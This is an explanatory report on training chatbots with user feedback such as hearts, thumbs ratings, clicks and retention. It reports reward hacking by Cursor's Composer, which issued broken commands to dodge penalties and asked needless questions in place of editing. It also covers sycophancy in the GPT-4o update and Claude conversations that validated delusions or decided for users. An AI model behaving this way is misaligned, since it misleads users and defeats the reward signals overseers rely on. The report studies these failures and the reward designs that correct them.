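Version 14, which had the largest gain in breadth, replied in the user's own language much more often than version 13. It did so in 92% of Spanish test cases, up from 58%, and in 90% of test cases in Hindi written in Latin letters, up from 45%. Users who can now read the replies have a good reason to come back. Average reply length fell from 68 tokens (words or parts of words) in version 8 to 45 in version 15.

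#### Tone, preaching and emoji

The chatbots' responses became more cheerful and less preachy. A language model classified 47% of version 1's responses as positive in sentiment, compared with 63% of version 8's. The share it classified as free of a moralising or lecturing tone rose from 76% in version 4 to 95% in version 11. These changes fit the predictions that warmth raises approval and that lecturing users lowers it.

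The timing of these changes weakens the case that live feedback caused them. Most of the drop in preachiness came before the launch, since 91% of version 7's responses were already free of it. The published figures for sentiment end with version 8, which came out three weeks after the launch, and half of the rise had happened by version 7. Much of the change therefore came from annotators, internal testers, and developers who considered preachiness a fault and monitored it. The results mostly reflect what paid judges find engaging, which may not match what users reward.

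Nie and colleagues give inconsistent figures for emoji. They describe a surge around versions 11 and 12, which they say they later corrected, and a relative change of 238.5% across the whole project. But their appendix shows emoji in 27.8% of version 1's responses and 16.7% of version 12's, a relative fall of 40%. The 238.5% figure matches the growth in responses containing a list, from 3.9% to 13.2%, so they seem to have reported it for emoji by mistake.

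A small experiment provides better evidence that training can increase emoji use. The researchers removed all emoji from the responses before the reward model scored them, so it could not reward emoji directly. The average number of emoji per response still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 steps of reinforcement learning. The researchers conclude that the policy copied and exaggerated the style of earlier messages in the conversation. Alternatively, responses with emoji may also have had more enthusiastic wording. If the reward model gave that wording higher scores, training could have made emoji more common as well.

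General knowledge showed little sign of decline. Scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, rose from 83.2% in version 8 to 84.5% in version 14, though scores on one programming test fell from 70.0% to 55.8%. Nie and colleagues mixed general training data into each round to protect such abilities. Neither test measures whether a character tells the truth in a friendly conversation.

#### Version 12

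Version 12 won 70.7% of the reward model's comparisons on public prompts, the highest rate of any version. On prompts from internal testers, however, it won only 43.7% of the same reward model's comparisons with version 11. In the A/B test, breadth did not change and depth fell by 2.9%. Nie and colleagues concluded that training had pushed the policy towards responses that the reward model scored unreliably.

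They concluded that win rates should stay below 65% and write that versions 13 to 15 did so, but version 14 reached 68.1%. It also had the largest gain in breadth of any version. Version 11 had exceeded the limit too, and it greatly increased depth. A high win rate alone therefore seems a poor warning sign. The gap between the two sets of prompts was more distinctive, at 27 points for version 12 and at most 11 for any other public version. Using that gap as a warning is still tentative, because there was only one failure to learn from.

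### Why Meta did not use user signals as a direct reward

Nie and colleagues had trained models to predict several user reactions. In a small study, predicted continuation and predicted thumbs-up gave win rates between versions similar to those from the annotators' reward model. The researchers still decided against using either as a direct reward in reinforcement learning, citing the failure of version 12 and four biases in the signals.

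Two of the biases come from when people press the thumbs-up button. They tend to press it after a concrete answer rather than a clarifying question. They also tend to press it at the end of a conversation, which trains the reward model to score flattery higher. When Han and colleagues trained Meta AI on heart reactions, questions became rarer and farewells more common, which matches both biases.

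The other two biases come from the conversation around the response. A reward model can predict reactions from the type of chat or from the user's mood in earlier turns. These biases should do less to push the policy in a particular direction, because the reinforcement learning method compares several responses to the same prompt, and a bonus for the type of chat or the user's mood raises all their scores equally. But when a reward model can predict reactions this way, training puts less pressure on it to learn what makes a response good, and the remaining differences between its scores for those responses may be little more than noise.

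The agreement with annotators concerned ordinary versions of the chatbot, and two signals that agree on those can diverge once a model is trained to produce responses that score highly on one of them. Used as additional scores for ranking candidate responses, the user signals could influence training without the policy being directly optimized for them. This selection is weaker, but a preference for farewells among the top candidates would still enter the training data.

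Nie and colleagues do not explain how much user signals contributed to version 12. Its failure is evidence against optimizing any learned reward too hard, including one based on annotators' judgments, rather than against user feedback in particular.

### Conversation length and return visits at Chai

*Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (Irvine, Boubert and colleagues, 2023) compared different engagement signals as rewards, which neither Meta trial did. This older experiment ran on Chai, an app where people talk to chatbots that play friends, mentors or fictional characters. It used GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model far weaker than current ones. For each message, GPT-J wrote four replies, and the app showed the one that a reward model scored highest. The researchers did not retrain GPT-J on the feedback.

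The study compared using each of three reward models with using none, and followed new users for 30 days. The first reward model predicted whether the user would continue the conversation, the second whether the user would accept the reply without asking for a new one, and the third whether the user would do both.

| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Requests for a new reply | Users active on day 30 |
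|---|---|---|---|
| User continues | +23.6% | −8.7% | +12.1% |
| User does not ask for a new reply | +3.6% | −7.9% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | −8.2% | +30.3% |

Choosing replies that kept people talking produced the longest conversations but the smallest gain in retention. Choosing replies that people did not want to replace produced twice that gain, though it barely lengthened conversations. Each retention figure has a margin of error of about 4.5 points, so the exact ratio is uncertain.

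The model by Kleinberg and colleagues allows this kind of separation, since in it a longer session need not be more valuable. A reply can keep someone typing because it is absorbing, leaves a question unanswered or misses the point. Requests for new replies don't explain the difference, since all three reward models reduced them by about the same amount. Irvine and colleagues measured use rather than the content of the replies, so their trial can't show which features made people return. On a companion app, returning every day may reflect dependence as well as enjoyment.

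Explicit ratings were a much weaker guide to conversation length. Chai asked users to rate 5% of replies from one to four stars, and 84% of the ratings were four stars. A reward model that predicted four-star ratings had no clear effect on length (+1.2%, with a margin of 2.5 points). Models that predicted at least two stars or at least three stars increased it by about 9% and 10%, respectively. Because most ratings were four stars, the low ratings were more informative. Irvine and colleagues did not test whether selecting for stars made users more satisfied, although one would expect stars to measure satisfaction.

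They also found that engagement depends on reply speed as well as the text. Delaying each reply by one second shortened conversations by 3%, and a two-second delay shortened them by 6%. If a candidate model is faster than the current one, some of its engagement gain in an A/B test can therefore come from speed rather than better answers. The paper still has blanks where some results should be, so its smaller findings call for some caution.

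### Advertisements trained on clicks

Meta has also trained a language model on clicks, the signal used in the Upworthy research. Facebook offers advertisers a tool that rewrites their ad text in several ways and lets them choose which versions to run. In *Improving Generative Ad Text on Facebook using Reinforcement Learning*, Jiang, Nikulkov and colleagues (2025) trained a model called AdLlama for this tool.

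Their reward model learned from about 7 million pairs of human-written advertisements. The ads in each pair had the same image and target audience but different text, and the one with the higher click rate counted as better. This resembles Upworthy's comparison of headlines for the same story. However, Facebook's software tests the versions and favours the more successful one while the campaign runs, so the two texts may not have reached exactly the same mix of people.

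The reward model picked the more clicked text only about 57% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Training on it still raised click rates, since a weak preference can have a measurable effect when applied to every text the model writes. In a ten-week trial with 34,849 American advertisers in early 2024, those using AdLlama had a click rate 6.7% higher than those using a model trained only to imitate good advertisements. The rates were about 3.3% and 3.1%, and the 95% confidence interval for the relative increase runs from roughly 0.7% to 13%.

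Better wording may explain only part of the increase. Advertisers with AdLlama also created 18.5% more versions of their advertisements, and Facebook shows the most successful versions more often. Having more versions to choose from could raise the click rate even if the average text were no better. The extra versions suggest that advertisers liked what the model wrote, so its texts had to please both the advertisers who selected them and the readers who clicked.

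The training had familiar side effects. The model drifted towards long texts, so Jiang and colleagues subtracted a penalty for length from its reward. After too many training steps, the reward kept rising while the text became repetitive or irrelevant. To decide when to stop, they used a second reward model trained on different data and a small number of human judgements.

The trial measured clicks rather than the content of AdLlama's advertisements, so it can't show whether they became more alarming or less accurate, as some of the sales pitches by El and Zou's models did. Jiang and colleagues point out that advertisers ultimately want sales, but the team trained on clicks because purchases are too rare to give a clear signal.

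### Coding assistants

Programmers can run the code an assistant writes, so their feedback is more likely to reflect whether the code works. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, has trained two products on its users' behaviour. The simpler one, Tab, predicts a programmer's next edit and suggests it, and the programmer accepts by pressing the Tab key. Tab handles more than 400 million requests a day.

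Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, illustrate their reward with a simple example. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. If the probability of acceptance is $p$, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

$$0.75\,p - 0.25\,(1-p) = p - 0.25$$

The model therefore does best by suggesting code only when the chance of acceptance is above 25%. The real reward is more complicated and accounts for the size of the suggestion. Without an adjustment like this, a model could get many acceptances by completing only short, obvious pieces of code.

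The new model made 21% fewer suggestions, and its acceptance rate was 28% higher. The total number of accepted suggestions therefore hardly changed ($0.79 \times 1.28 \approx 1.01$), so the main benefit was fewer interruptions. The reward made this possible because it penalized unwanted suggestions but neither rewarded nor penalized the model for making no suggestion. Meta's chatbot had no such option under the heart reward, because it had to reply and every reply without a heart counted as a failure.

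People can accept a suggestion in a fraction of a second, though, and the code may later turn out to be wrong. Composer, Cursor's model for larger programming tasks, learns partly from what users do after it edits their code. In an A/B test, Jackson and colleagues found that its edits stayed in the user's code 2.28% more often after training on live feedback, and that dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. They give no margins of error. The new version also responded 10.3% faster, which may itself have pleased users.

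Feedback from people who could check the work did not prevent reward hacking in Composer, Cursor's coding model. Cursor at first discarded training examples in which Composer issued an invalid command to other software, such as a command to open a file. Composer learned to issue broken commands on tasks where it was likely to fail, which kept those failures from reducing its reward. Later it began to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it could not lose reward for code it had not written. The share of responses with edits fell sharply until Cursor noticed and changed the reward.

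Composer learned to ask too many questions, while the models trained on hearts learned to ask too few. It isn't clear that users wanted either change. Hearts tend to go to messages that end a conversation, and Composer's reward didn't penalize putting off the work.

Jackson and colleagues argue that reward hacks are harder to get away with in a live product, because people trying to get something done will notice when the model fails them. This argument is more convincing for code that crashes than for a pleasant farewell, which most users have no reason to complain about. Even for code, an edit that stays in place is only partial evidence of quality, because an edit with a hidden security flaw can remain for years.

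## What OpenAI's and Anthropic's own rating data showed

OpenAI has described what happened when it added ChatGPT users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the reward used to train one update, and Anthropic has studied which Claude conversations users rate highly.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI began releasing a new version of GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, on Thursday 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. Users complained almost at once that it praised them excessively. When one of them mockingly asked whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that it had potential. On Sunday night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation, to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day.

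OpenAI writes that, besides flattering users, the model validated doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. This is consistent with the prediction that approval favours warmth over anger in the chatbot's own tone, because a warm, supportive reply can encourage anger that the user already feels.

The update combined several changes, including the additional reward based on thumbs ratings, more recent data and improvements to memory, which lets ChatGPT draw on earlier conversations. Each had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It thought user feedback had probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy, because it sometimes favours more agreeable answers. OpenAI had also seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases, but had no evidence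 that it did so broadly.

Changes that each have a small effect can have a large effect together when training responds strongly to reward. Suppose that 20% of the reference model's answers are flattering, that they earn 0.1 less reward than plain ones, and that $\beta = 0.02$. Training then cuts the flattering share to 0.2%. If three changes each raise the reward for flattery by 0.04, one change brings the share to 1.2%, two bring it to 8%, and all three bring it to 40%. A company that tested each change separately would see only the rise from 0.2% to 1.2%.

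*What OpenAI Did When ChatGPT Users Lost Touch With Reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025) describes how OpenAI chose this version. The New York Times interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees. Engineers had made many versions of GPT-4o with slightly different recipes and kept the handful that scored highest on tests of intelligence and safety. In A/B tests of these finalists, users preferred the answers of a version known internally as HH and were more likely to come back to it daily, according to four employees.

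The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone then tried HH and thought it felt off, tried too hard to prolong conversations, and was extravagant in its approval of users. Three employees said the team created a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy. OpenAI gave a milder account, saying that it had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while, but that its hands-on testers did not explicitly flag it in this version and that some were more concerned about tone and style. Both accounts can be true if the team discussed the problem without formally raising it as a reason to stop the release. OpenAI also had no pre-release test for sycophancy, so the testers had no score to weigh against the good A/B results.

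### How much the thumbs reward contributed

OpenAI would have to train the same update with and without the thumbs reward to isolate its effect, much as Meta did with hearts. It has published no such test, nor any figure for how much more sycophantic HH was than the version before it. The public evidence is OpenAI's own diagnosis, which the company called early, and in which it listed user feedback as one of several likely causes. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that OpenAI was blunter internally, concluding that it had given too much weight in training to exchanges that users liked.

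GG, the version that OpenAI restored, was first released in late March and was sycophantic too, which counts against the thumbs reward as the whole explanation. Sam Altman, the company's chief executive, wrote that "the last couple of" updates had made ChatGPT too sycophantic, and these included GG. OpenAI went back to GG anyway to keep its gains in mathematics, science and coding. If the thumbs reward was new in HH, it can't explain GG's sycophancy.

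It is unclear, however, how new the reward was. In its first account, OpenAI said that it already used thumbs ratings to teach its models and that the update had "focused too much on short-term feedback". In its second, it said that the update introduced an additional reward signal. OpenAI may have used ratings in some other way before the update, in which case they could have influenced GG as well.

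The evidence that user signals influenced the release is much stronger, since OpenAI says it launched HH because of them. Relying on those signals could have favoured a flattering candidate regardless of how the thumbs reward affected training. But the finalists differed in many ways, so users may have preferred HH because its answers were better, despite the flattery.

In the model by Kleinberg and colleagues, return visits are better evidence of benefit than session length. But people returned more often to the version that OpenAI soon withdrew, so this measure did not reveal the problem either. Flattery may bring people back, or the test may have been too short for them to tire of it.

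The complaints after the release don't show that most users disliked HH. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time, so even if only one in a thousand objected, half a million people could post their most absurd examples publicly. An A/B test on a small share of users produces fewer such examples and averages them with the rest of the results.

### What OpenAI has done since

OpenAI promised to treat behaviour problems such as deception and personality as reasons to block a release, even when A/B tests look good. It also promised to add sycophancy tests to its pre-release checks, give more weight to hands-on testing, and let some users try new models early. In its first account, OpenAI said it would revise its use of feedback to "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction". It did not promise in either account to stop rewarding models for thumbs-ups. OpenAI still considered these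 ratings useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

OpenAI said in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025) that by August it had changed how it used feedback, but it did not explain the change. It said it cared less about how much time people spent in ChatGPT than about whether they had done what they came for. It still tracked whether they returned daily, weekly or monthly, and took returning as a sign that the product was useful.

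OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the company scored responses for sycophancy, on conversations resembling real use, and used the scores as a reward in training. On a fixed set of test messages, GPT-5's standard version scored 0.052 and the latest GPT-4o scored 0.145, where lower is better. In early A/B tests on real traffic, sycophantic responses were 69% less common with GPT-5 among free users and 75% less common among paying users.

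These results show that sycophancy can fall sharply when a developer trains against it. They don't show how much of GPT-4o's sycophancy came from training on thumbs ratings, because GPT-5 differed from it in much more than this reward. OpenAI also still uses user signals in GPT-5. It trains the router, which sends each prompt to either a fast model or a slower reasoning model, partly on which responses users prefer and when they switch models.

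Some users complained that GPT-5 was colder and felt they had lost a friend. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, told staff that the safer version was not connecting with users. He linked to a memo whose goals included raising daily active users by 5% by the end of the year. That same month, OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* introduced a test for unhealthy emotional reliance and reported that, in conversations about distress, an updated model gave 65–80% fewer responses that fell short of the company's standards.

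None of these documents gives the weight of user ratings in the reward, but legal proceedings may reveal more. In June 2026, 42 state attorneys general demanded OpenAI's records on sycophancy and user retention, among other subjects, according to Tech Times' *ChatGPT Faces 42-State Probe* (2026). In October, eight states filed separate lawsuits, which *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes as coordinated. According to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), the states allege that OpenAI engineered ChatGPT to win users' trust by being agreeable and engaging, and that ChatGPT then reinforced delusions and gave dangerous medical advice. These allegations are not themselves evidence of what OpenAI rewarded. OpenAI replied that it focuses on product safety and has built protections for young users that many competitors lack.

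### Disempowerment potential in Claude conversations

Anthropic has published much more data on how ratings relate to the content of conversations. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) examined about 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. They call a person disempowered to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentically their own, or their actions conflict with their values. A transcript rarely shows what someone truly values, so the researchers mainly measured disempowerment potential, meaning that a conversation could disempower the person. They distinguished three kinds of disempowerment potential.

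| Kind of potential | Typical case | Severe | Moderate or severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | Claude confirms a user's belief that the government is plotting against them | 1 in 1,300 | 1 in 210 |
| Value judgement distortion | The user keeps asking Claude whether they are a good person and accepts its verdict | 1 in 2,100 | 1 in 190 |
| Action distortion | Claude writes messages to a partner and the user sends them unchanged | 1 in 6,000 | 1 in 110 |

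Severe forms of each kind occurred in fewer than one in a thousand conversations. At least one kind reached the moderate level in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in fewer than 1% of those about software.

Claude models, rather than researchers, read the conversations. A small model discarded clearly irrelevant ones, such as purely technical conversations, and a larger model rated the rest from "none" to "severe" on each scale. Claude models also grouped similar cases and summarised them. Reality distortion usually came from Claude validating what the user already believed, and it seldom made up false information. In some conversations Claude responded to supposed evidence of surveillance with "CONFIRMED" or "SMOKING GUN". In others it called users' partners "toxic", "narcissistic" or "abusive".

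This language is emphatic and often moral, and it usually supported the user's side. Sharma and colleagues did not measure how such wording related to ratings, so their results only indirectly address the prediction that users give higher ratings to moral language that supports their side.

### How users rated these conversations

Pressing a thumbs button in Claude sends the full text of the conversation to Anthropic. Sharma and colleagues ran the same analysis on 563,612 rated interactions from October 2024 to November 2025, of which 79.8% had a thumbs-up. Interactions with moderate or severe potential of each of the three kinds had a higher thumbs-up rate than this baseline. The same pattern appeared in every domain, so the difference isn't simply due to people rating personal conversations more generously than coding.

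The researchers also looked for signs that the potential for disempowerment had become actual disempowerment. The thumbs-up rate was still above the baseline when users seemed to have adopted a false belief, but well below it when they seemed to have acted against their values or adopted a judgement that wasn't their own. The signs of these last two outcomes often included regret, such as "I should have listened to my own intuition", so low ratings are unsurprising. The contrast still fits the prediction that ratings reward accuracy only where people can check it, because someone who believes a falsehood has no reason to mark it down.

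The result for adopted value judgements is the weakest of these. The researchers found no such cases in the 1.5 million conversations from December, and no real examples to check the classifier against while they were developing it.

#### Who rates and what they rate

People who rate their conversations may differ from other users, and they probably rate the best and worst ones most often. The screening step kept 7% of ordinary conversations for closer analysis, but 22% of a sample of rated ones. It mainly removed technical exchanges with no sign of personal reliance or distress, so personal matters seem to be roughly three times as common among rated conversations. A company that trained on these ratings would learn disproportionately from the conversations where disempowerment is most likely.

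The thumbs-up rate also changed over time, rising from about 74% in the last three months of 2024 to 84% in October 2025. Disempowerment potential became more common over the same period, especially after May 2025. Comparing all the flagged interactions with one overall baseline therefore exaggerates the difference, because more of them come from months when ratings were high. If such interactions became twice as common from June 2025 onwards, timing alone would put their thumbs-up rate about one point above the baseline, which could explain only a small gap.

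Sharma and colleagues could not say why disempowerment potential had increased. New Claude models came out in May 2025, but the rise was gradual. Users may also have become more willing to discuss personal problems, or they may have had fewer technical failures to complain about as the models improved. Anthropic reports that sycophancy has been declining across generations of its models, so increased flattery is not an obvious explanation.

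The study also looked for a link between disempowerment and popularity. In months when conversations about mental health made up more of the rated data, a larger share of them showed disempowerment potential (correlation 0.92). For software, the correlation was −0.92. But these are trends over only 14 months, and any two quantities that rise together will correlate strongly whether or not users prefer disempowering answers.

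#### What the classifiers could get wrong

The researchers checked their classifiers against one person's ratings of 50 conversations on seven scales, which gave 350 comparisons. Claude Opus 4.5 chose the same level as the person in 74% of them and was within one level in 96%. But there are only four levels (none, mild, moderate and severe), and the analysis of thumbs ratings depends on the line between mild and moderate, so an error of one level can put a conversation in the wrong group.

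Classifier errors matter more when a category is rare. If 1% of conversations had moderate or severe potential, and the classifier caught all of them but also wrongly flagged 1% of the rest, about half of the flagged conversations would be mistakes. But random mistakes would pull the flagged group's thumbs-up rate towards the baseline, so they would make a real difference look smaller rather than produce a false one.

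A more serious problem is that the classifiers judged the user's behaviour as well as Claude's. Under their instructions, pushback counted as a sign that the user was still thinking independently, and unquestioning acceptance counted as a sign of higher disempowerment potential. A user who objects to an answer is therefore less likely to be in the flagged group and more likely to press thumbs-down. Some of the flagged group's higher approval could come from this definition, even if nobody rated an answer more highly for being disempowering.

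The ratings also covered whole conversations, and nobody knows how the same users would have rated a different answer. Suppose people who ask "Am I wrong?" give a thumbs-up 90% of the time whatever Claude replies, and other people do so 78% of the time. If disempowering answers occur only in the first group, those answers will get above-average ratings, but training on the ratings would not favour them over other answers to the same question. The same pattern appeared within each domain, which makes this explanation less likely but doesn't rule it out, because people who discuss the same subject can still differ in how generously they rate.

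### What Anthropic's preference model rewarded

Sharma and colleagues used a preference model (a reward model trained on comparisons) to compare answers to the same prompt. Anthropic had trained it to favour helpful, honest and harmless responses. The researchers used Claude to generate 3,600 conversations that might lead an assistant to give a disempowering answer, and kept the 360 that most reliably produced one. They then used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to write 32 responses to each conversation, and Claude Opus 4.5 to classify whether each response supported disempowerment.

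They then applied best-of-N sampling with this preference model. As N grew, the share of disempowering responses did not change substantially. For comparison, they tried two artificial scorers, one that always scored disempowering responses lower and one that always scored them higher. The first picks a disempowering response only if all N are disempowering, so the rate drops quickly whenever the model writes a mixture. The real preference model therefore had both kinds of response to choose from but did not consistently favor either.

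In the thumbs data, by contrast, disempowerment potential was associated with higher approval. One explanation is that training for honesty and harmlessness offsets what users reward in the moment. But one analysis used real conversations and the other used invented prompts, so we can't attribute the difference to the scoring alone.

The researchers published four examples in which the preference model scored the disempowering response higher.

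| What the user asked | Response that told the user what to do | Response that left the choice to the user |
|---|---|---|
| Which task to do next when overwhelmed | 0.84 | −0.14 |
| Whether to give in to a toddler's tantrum over television | 1.25 | 0.56 |
| How to handle a crying daughter and her homework | 1.85 | 1.23 |
| Whether to message a flatmate about late bills | 1.03 | 0.63 |

If these scores follow the usual pairwise loss, the gaps correspond to a predicted 60% to 73% chance that people would prefer the more directive response. But these are selected examples, and the average showed no clear preference.

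The examples also make the label "disempowering" look strong. The overwhelmed user had not eaten by the afternoon and wrote "just decide for me". Both responses advised eating something and then returning to work, but the lower-scoring one added that the user knew their own situation best. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that their grader sometimes scored responses with identical advice differently because of such a remark alone, and sometimes gave different verdicts for no apparent reason. Inconsistent verdicts would tend to hide any preference the model had, so the flat result is only moderate evidence that it had none.

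### Whether users want to defer

Sharma and colleagues suggest that the high ratings may capture momentary satisfaction and miss later harm, or that people may have a robust desire to defer, in which case a thumbs-up accurately reflects what they want. The researchers point out that deferring is not always a mistake, since patients defer to doctors and some adults willingly give others authority over them. According to Anthropic, users in these conversations actively asked Claude to tell them what to do or to write something for them, and usually accepted the result with little resistance, rather than being passively manipulated.

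Later regret is the best evidence against treating such wishes as settled. Signs that users had acted against their values appeared in 0.018% of all conversations, or about one in 50 of those with moderate or severe action distortion potential. Signs that users had adopted false beliefs appeared in 0.048%, or about one in ten of those with reality distortion potential. Both figures are probably underestimates, because a person who regrets sending a message has little reason to return to the same chat and say so. Even so, many users may have handed over a decision and been content with the outcome.

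Deference to Claude is easier to defend for decisions than for beliefs, because someone who asks Claude to choose the next task knows they have handed over the choice. A high rating can't count as consent when it comes from someone Claude has convinced of a conspiracy, since they don't know they have lost anything.

### Linking the two cases

OpenAI changed GPT-4o's training and released the resulting model, but it made several changes at once and published few measurements, so the episode can't show how much of the sycophancy came from the ratings. Anthropic published detailed measurements from its Claude study but did not train a model on the ratings, so the study can't show that such training would make disempowerment more common.

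The two companies were also describing partly different behaviour. OpenAI's problem was flattery and validation. Anthropic's categories include both, but also cover blunt instructions and moral verdicts the user asked for. Merely agreeing with a moral judgement the user has already made does not count as value judgement distortion. A model could become less flattering and still make more decisions for its users.

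In controlled experiments, people rated advice that took their side in a quarrel higher than advice that criticised them, which makes a causal link more plausible. Some of the approval in Claude's data may well have the same cause. But those experiments measured flattery in arranged conversations, so they can't show how large the effect is for Claude or ChatGPT.

Both cases suggest that company-wide averages are poor at detecting the harm. If moderate or severe reality distortion doubled from 0.5% to 1% of rated conversations, and users gave these conversations a thumbs-up ten percentage points more often than others, the overall thumbs-up rate would rise by only 0.05 points. That would look like a negligible improvement. OpenAI's A/B tests had a similar problem because they did not measure sycophancy and the overall signals were good.

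Anthropic could test the missing step without releasing anything, by training a reward model on Claude's thumbs ratings alone and repeating the best-of-N experiment with it. If the share of disempowering responses rose with N, that would mean users rate such responses higher than other answers to the same prompt. If the share stayed flat, the higher approval in the logs would more likely be due to differences in who was rating and what they were talking about.

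## Reward designs that could correct the signal

If such an experiment showed that users reward disempowering answers, a company could stop training on ratings, or keep them but change how they enter the reward. The table lists ways to make that change and, for each, the closest thing a company or research group has tried.

| Design | What training rewards | Closest use so far |
|---|---|---|
| Later judgement | Ratings that reflect an answer's consequences | Cursor trains its coding model partly on what users do after an edit |
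| Penalty | Approval minus a charge for flattery | OpenAI used sycophancy scores as a reward when training GPT-5 |
| Constraint | Approval, subject to a minimum for accuracy and helpfulness | Meta's live trial with hearts, which used fixed weights instead |
| Approval across groups | Approval that the rater's viewpoint does not explain | X applies it to fact-checking notes rather than chatbot answers |
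| Reweighting | Ratings adjusted for who gave them | Meta balances training conversations by character, language and region |
| Follow-up messages | Wording that the model would keep after reading the user's reply | Researchers trained models on logs of real chats |

### Ratings that reflect the consequences

A user who rates advice before acting on it is partly rating their own prediction of how it will turn out. The chatbot can influence that prediction, so it can earn a high rating by making the user too optimistic. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) proposes collecting the rating after the user has seen what happened.

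Waiting for real consequences is slow, and a company can't let people come to harm to get a training signal, so Liang and colleagues simulate the consequences. After a conversation, a simulated user makes a decision, such as buying a television. Another language model, called the world model, generates the outcome, and the simulated user rates the chatbot only after seeing it. The outcome doesn't depend on what the chatbot claimed, so exaggerating doesn't improve the chatbot's rating. Liang and colleagues argue that this holds even if the world model makes mistakes.

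The researchers tested the method on simulated shopping, restaurant recommendations and university course advice. The chatbot could see each option's price and eight features, while the user had to ask about them. Llama-3.1-70B simulated the users and compared pairs of conversations, producing 10,000 training comparisons for each setting. For shopping, the researchers measured real benefit by scoring a purchase that failed the user's requirement as −1, no purchase as 0, and a suitable purchase as the lowest suitable price divided by the price paid.

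When a small Llama model was trained on immediate judgements, satisfaction rose but the benefit score fell below zero. Both rose for the model trained with hindsight. When asked for a television with 8K resolution, the first model falsely claimed that two of the three options had it, while the model trained with hindsight said that none did.

The researchers then had 200 people shop with help from one of two trained models. People chose which questions to ask and read answers the models had written in advance.

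| Measure | Model trained on immediate judgements | Model trained on hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Rating before learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Benefit score (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate, based on whether buyers returned the item | 64% | 23% |

Ratings at the end of the conversation were almost the same, so a thumbs-up button would have given a company no reason to prefer the honest model.

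Shopping is an easy case for hindsight because one fact determines whether the purchase was a mistake, and the buyer soon learns it. For advice about a quarrel, a world model would have to predict how another person will react. The world model's mistakes could then affect the chatbot's training, even though the chatbot can't cause them. For example, if the world model were too optimistic about confronting people, the chatbot would get more reward by steering users towards confrontation.

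Hindsight can also inform some users more than others. In the study with people, only buyers learned whether their item met the requirement, and everyone else got no further information. A chatbot that talked people out of a good purchase would therefore avoid a bad rating, much as Cursor's model once avoided penalties by asking questions instead of editing code.

A live product could ask users a week later whether the advice had worked. Few would probably answer, and other events in the meantime could also have affected the outcome. A delay also doesn't correct ratings from users who never discover that the advice was wrong, and people in the three-week experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues kept rating a flattering AI as helpful. Asking about the outcome, such as whether a user who wanted advice about a quarrel has made up with the friend, may therefore work better than asking about the chatbot.

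#### Why a return visit is weaker evidence

Retention shows only that users opened the app again, not how they judge the advice they got, even though they have had time to act on it. Han and colleagues chose hearts as their signal partly because hearts were correlated with higher retention.

People can stop using a chatbot because it helped. Suppose one version gets users through a break-up in two weeks and another takes two months. The slower version will have more active users on day 30. To avoid choosing the slower version, a company would need to know why people left.

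A product can also raise retention by making the alternatives worse. In the example from Kleinberg and colleagues' model, the original content gave users a net benefit of 4 when time spent elsewhere was worth $W = 1$ per item. If heavy use weakens a person's friendships and $W$ falls to 0.9, the net benefit rises to 4.4. The chatbot is now more attractive relative to the rest of the person's life, although the person is no better off.

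Retention is more informative when users can discover mistakes and easily switch to a competitor, as programmers often can. Otherwise, a company would need a trial that also measures something outside the product, such as users' sleep, debts or time with friends.

### Subtracting the reward for flattery

A developer can also leave the ratings alone and charge the model for the behaviour they encourage. Shapira and colleagues worked out how large the charge should be. Let $A$ be 1 if an answer agrees with a user's mistake and 0 if it corrects the mistake. On prompts that contain a mistake, the reward $r$ becomes

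$$r_{\text{corrected}} = r - \lambda A, \qquad \lambda = \max\left\{0,\; \beta \log \frac{m_1}{m_0}\right\}$$

Here $m_1$ is the average of $e^{r/\beta}$ over the reference model's agreeing answers, and $m_0$ is the same average over its correcting answers. Ordinary training multiplies the odds of agreement by $m_1/m_0$, and the penalty divides them by $e^{\lambda/\beta}$. At this value of $\lambda$ the two effects cancel, and agreement is as common as it was before training. If ordinary training would have reduced agreement, the penalty is zero. Shapira and colleagues prove that, among all policies that don't increase agreement, the policy trained with this penalty is closest to the one ordinary training would have produced.

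The same formula works for flattery. In the earlier example, 20% of answers were flattering and earned 0.1 more reward than plain ones, so $m_1/m_0 = e^{0.1/\beta}$ and the right penalty is 0.10 at any $\beta$. At $\beta = 0.05$, other penalties give these results:

| Penalty | Flattering share after training |
|---|---|
| 0 | 65% |
| 0.07 | 31% |
| 0.10 | 20% |
| 0.13 | 12% |

Strong training magnifies the effect of an error in the penalty, just as it magnifies the effect of a difference in reward. At $\beta = 0.02$, a penalty of 0.07 would leave 53% of answers flattering.

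Comparing average rewards isn't always enough to set the penalty. In the example with charming flattery, flattering answers earned less than plain ones on average, so a developer comparing averages would see nothing to correct, but the formula gives a penalty of 0.15 at $\beta = 0.02$. This penalty brings flattery back to 20% but doesn't make it less charming, so nearly all of it is now the charming kind, which was only a tenth of the flattery before training.

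#### Finding the flattery

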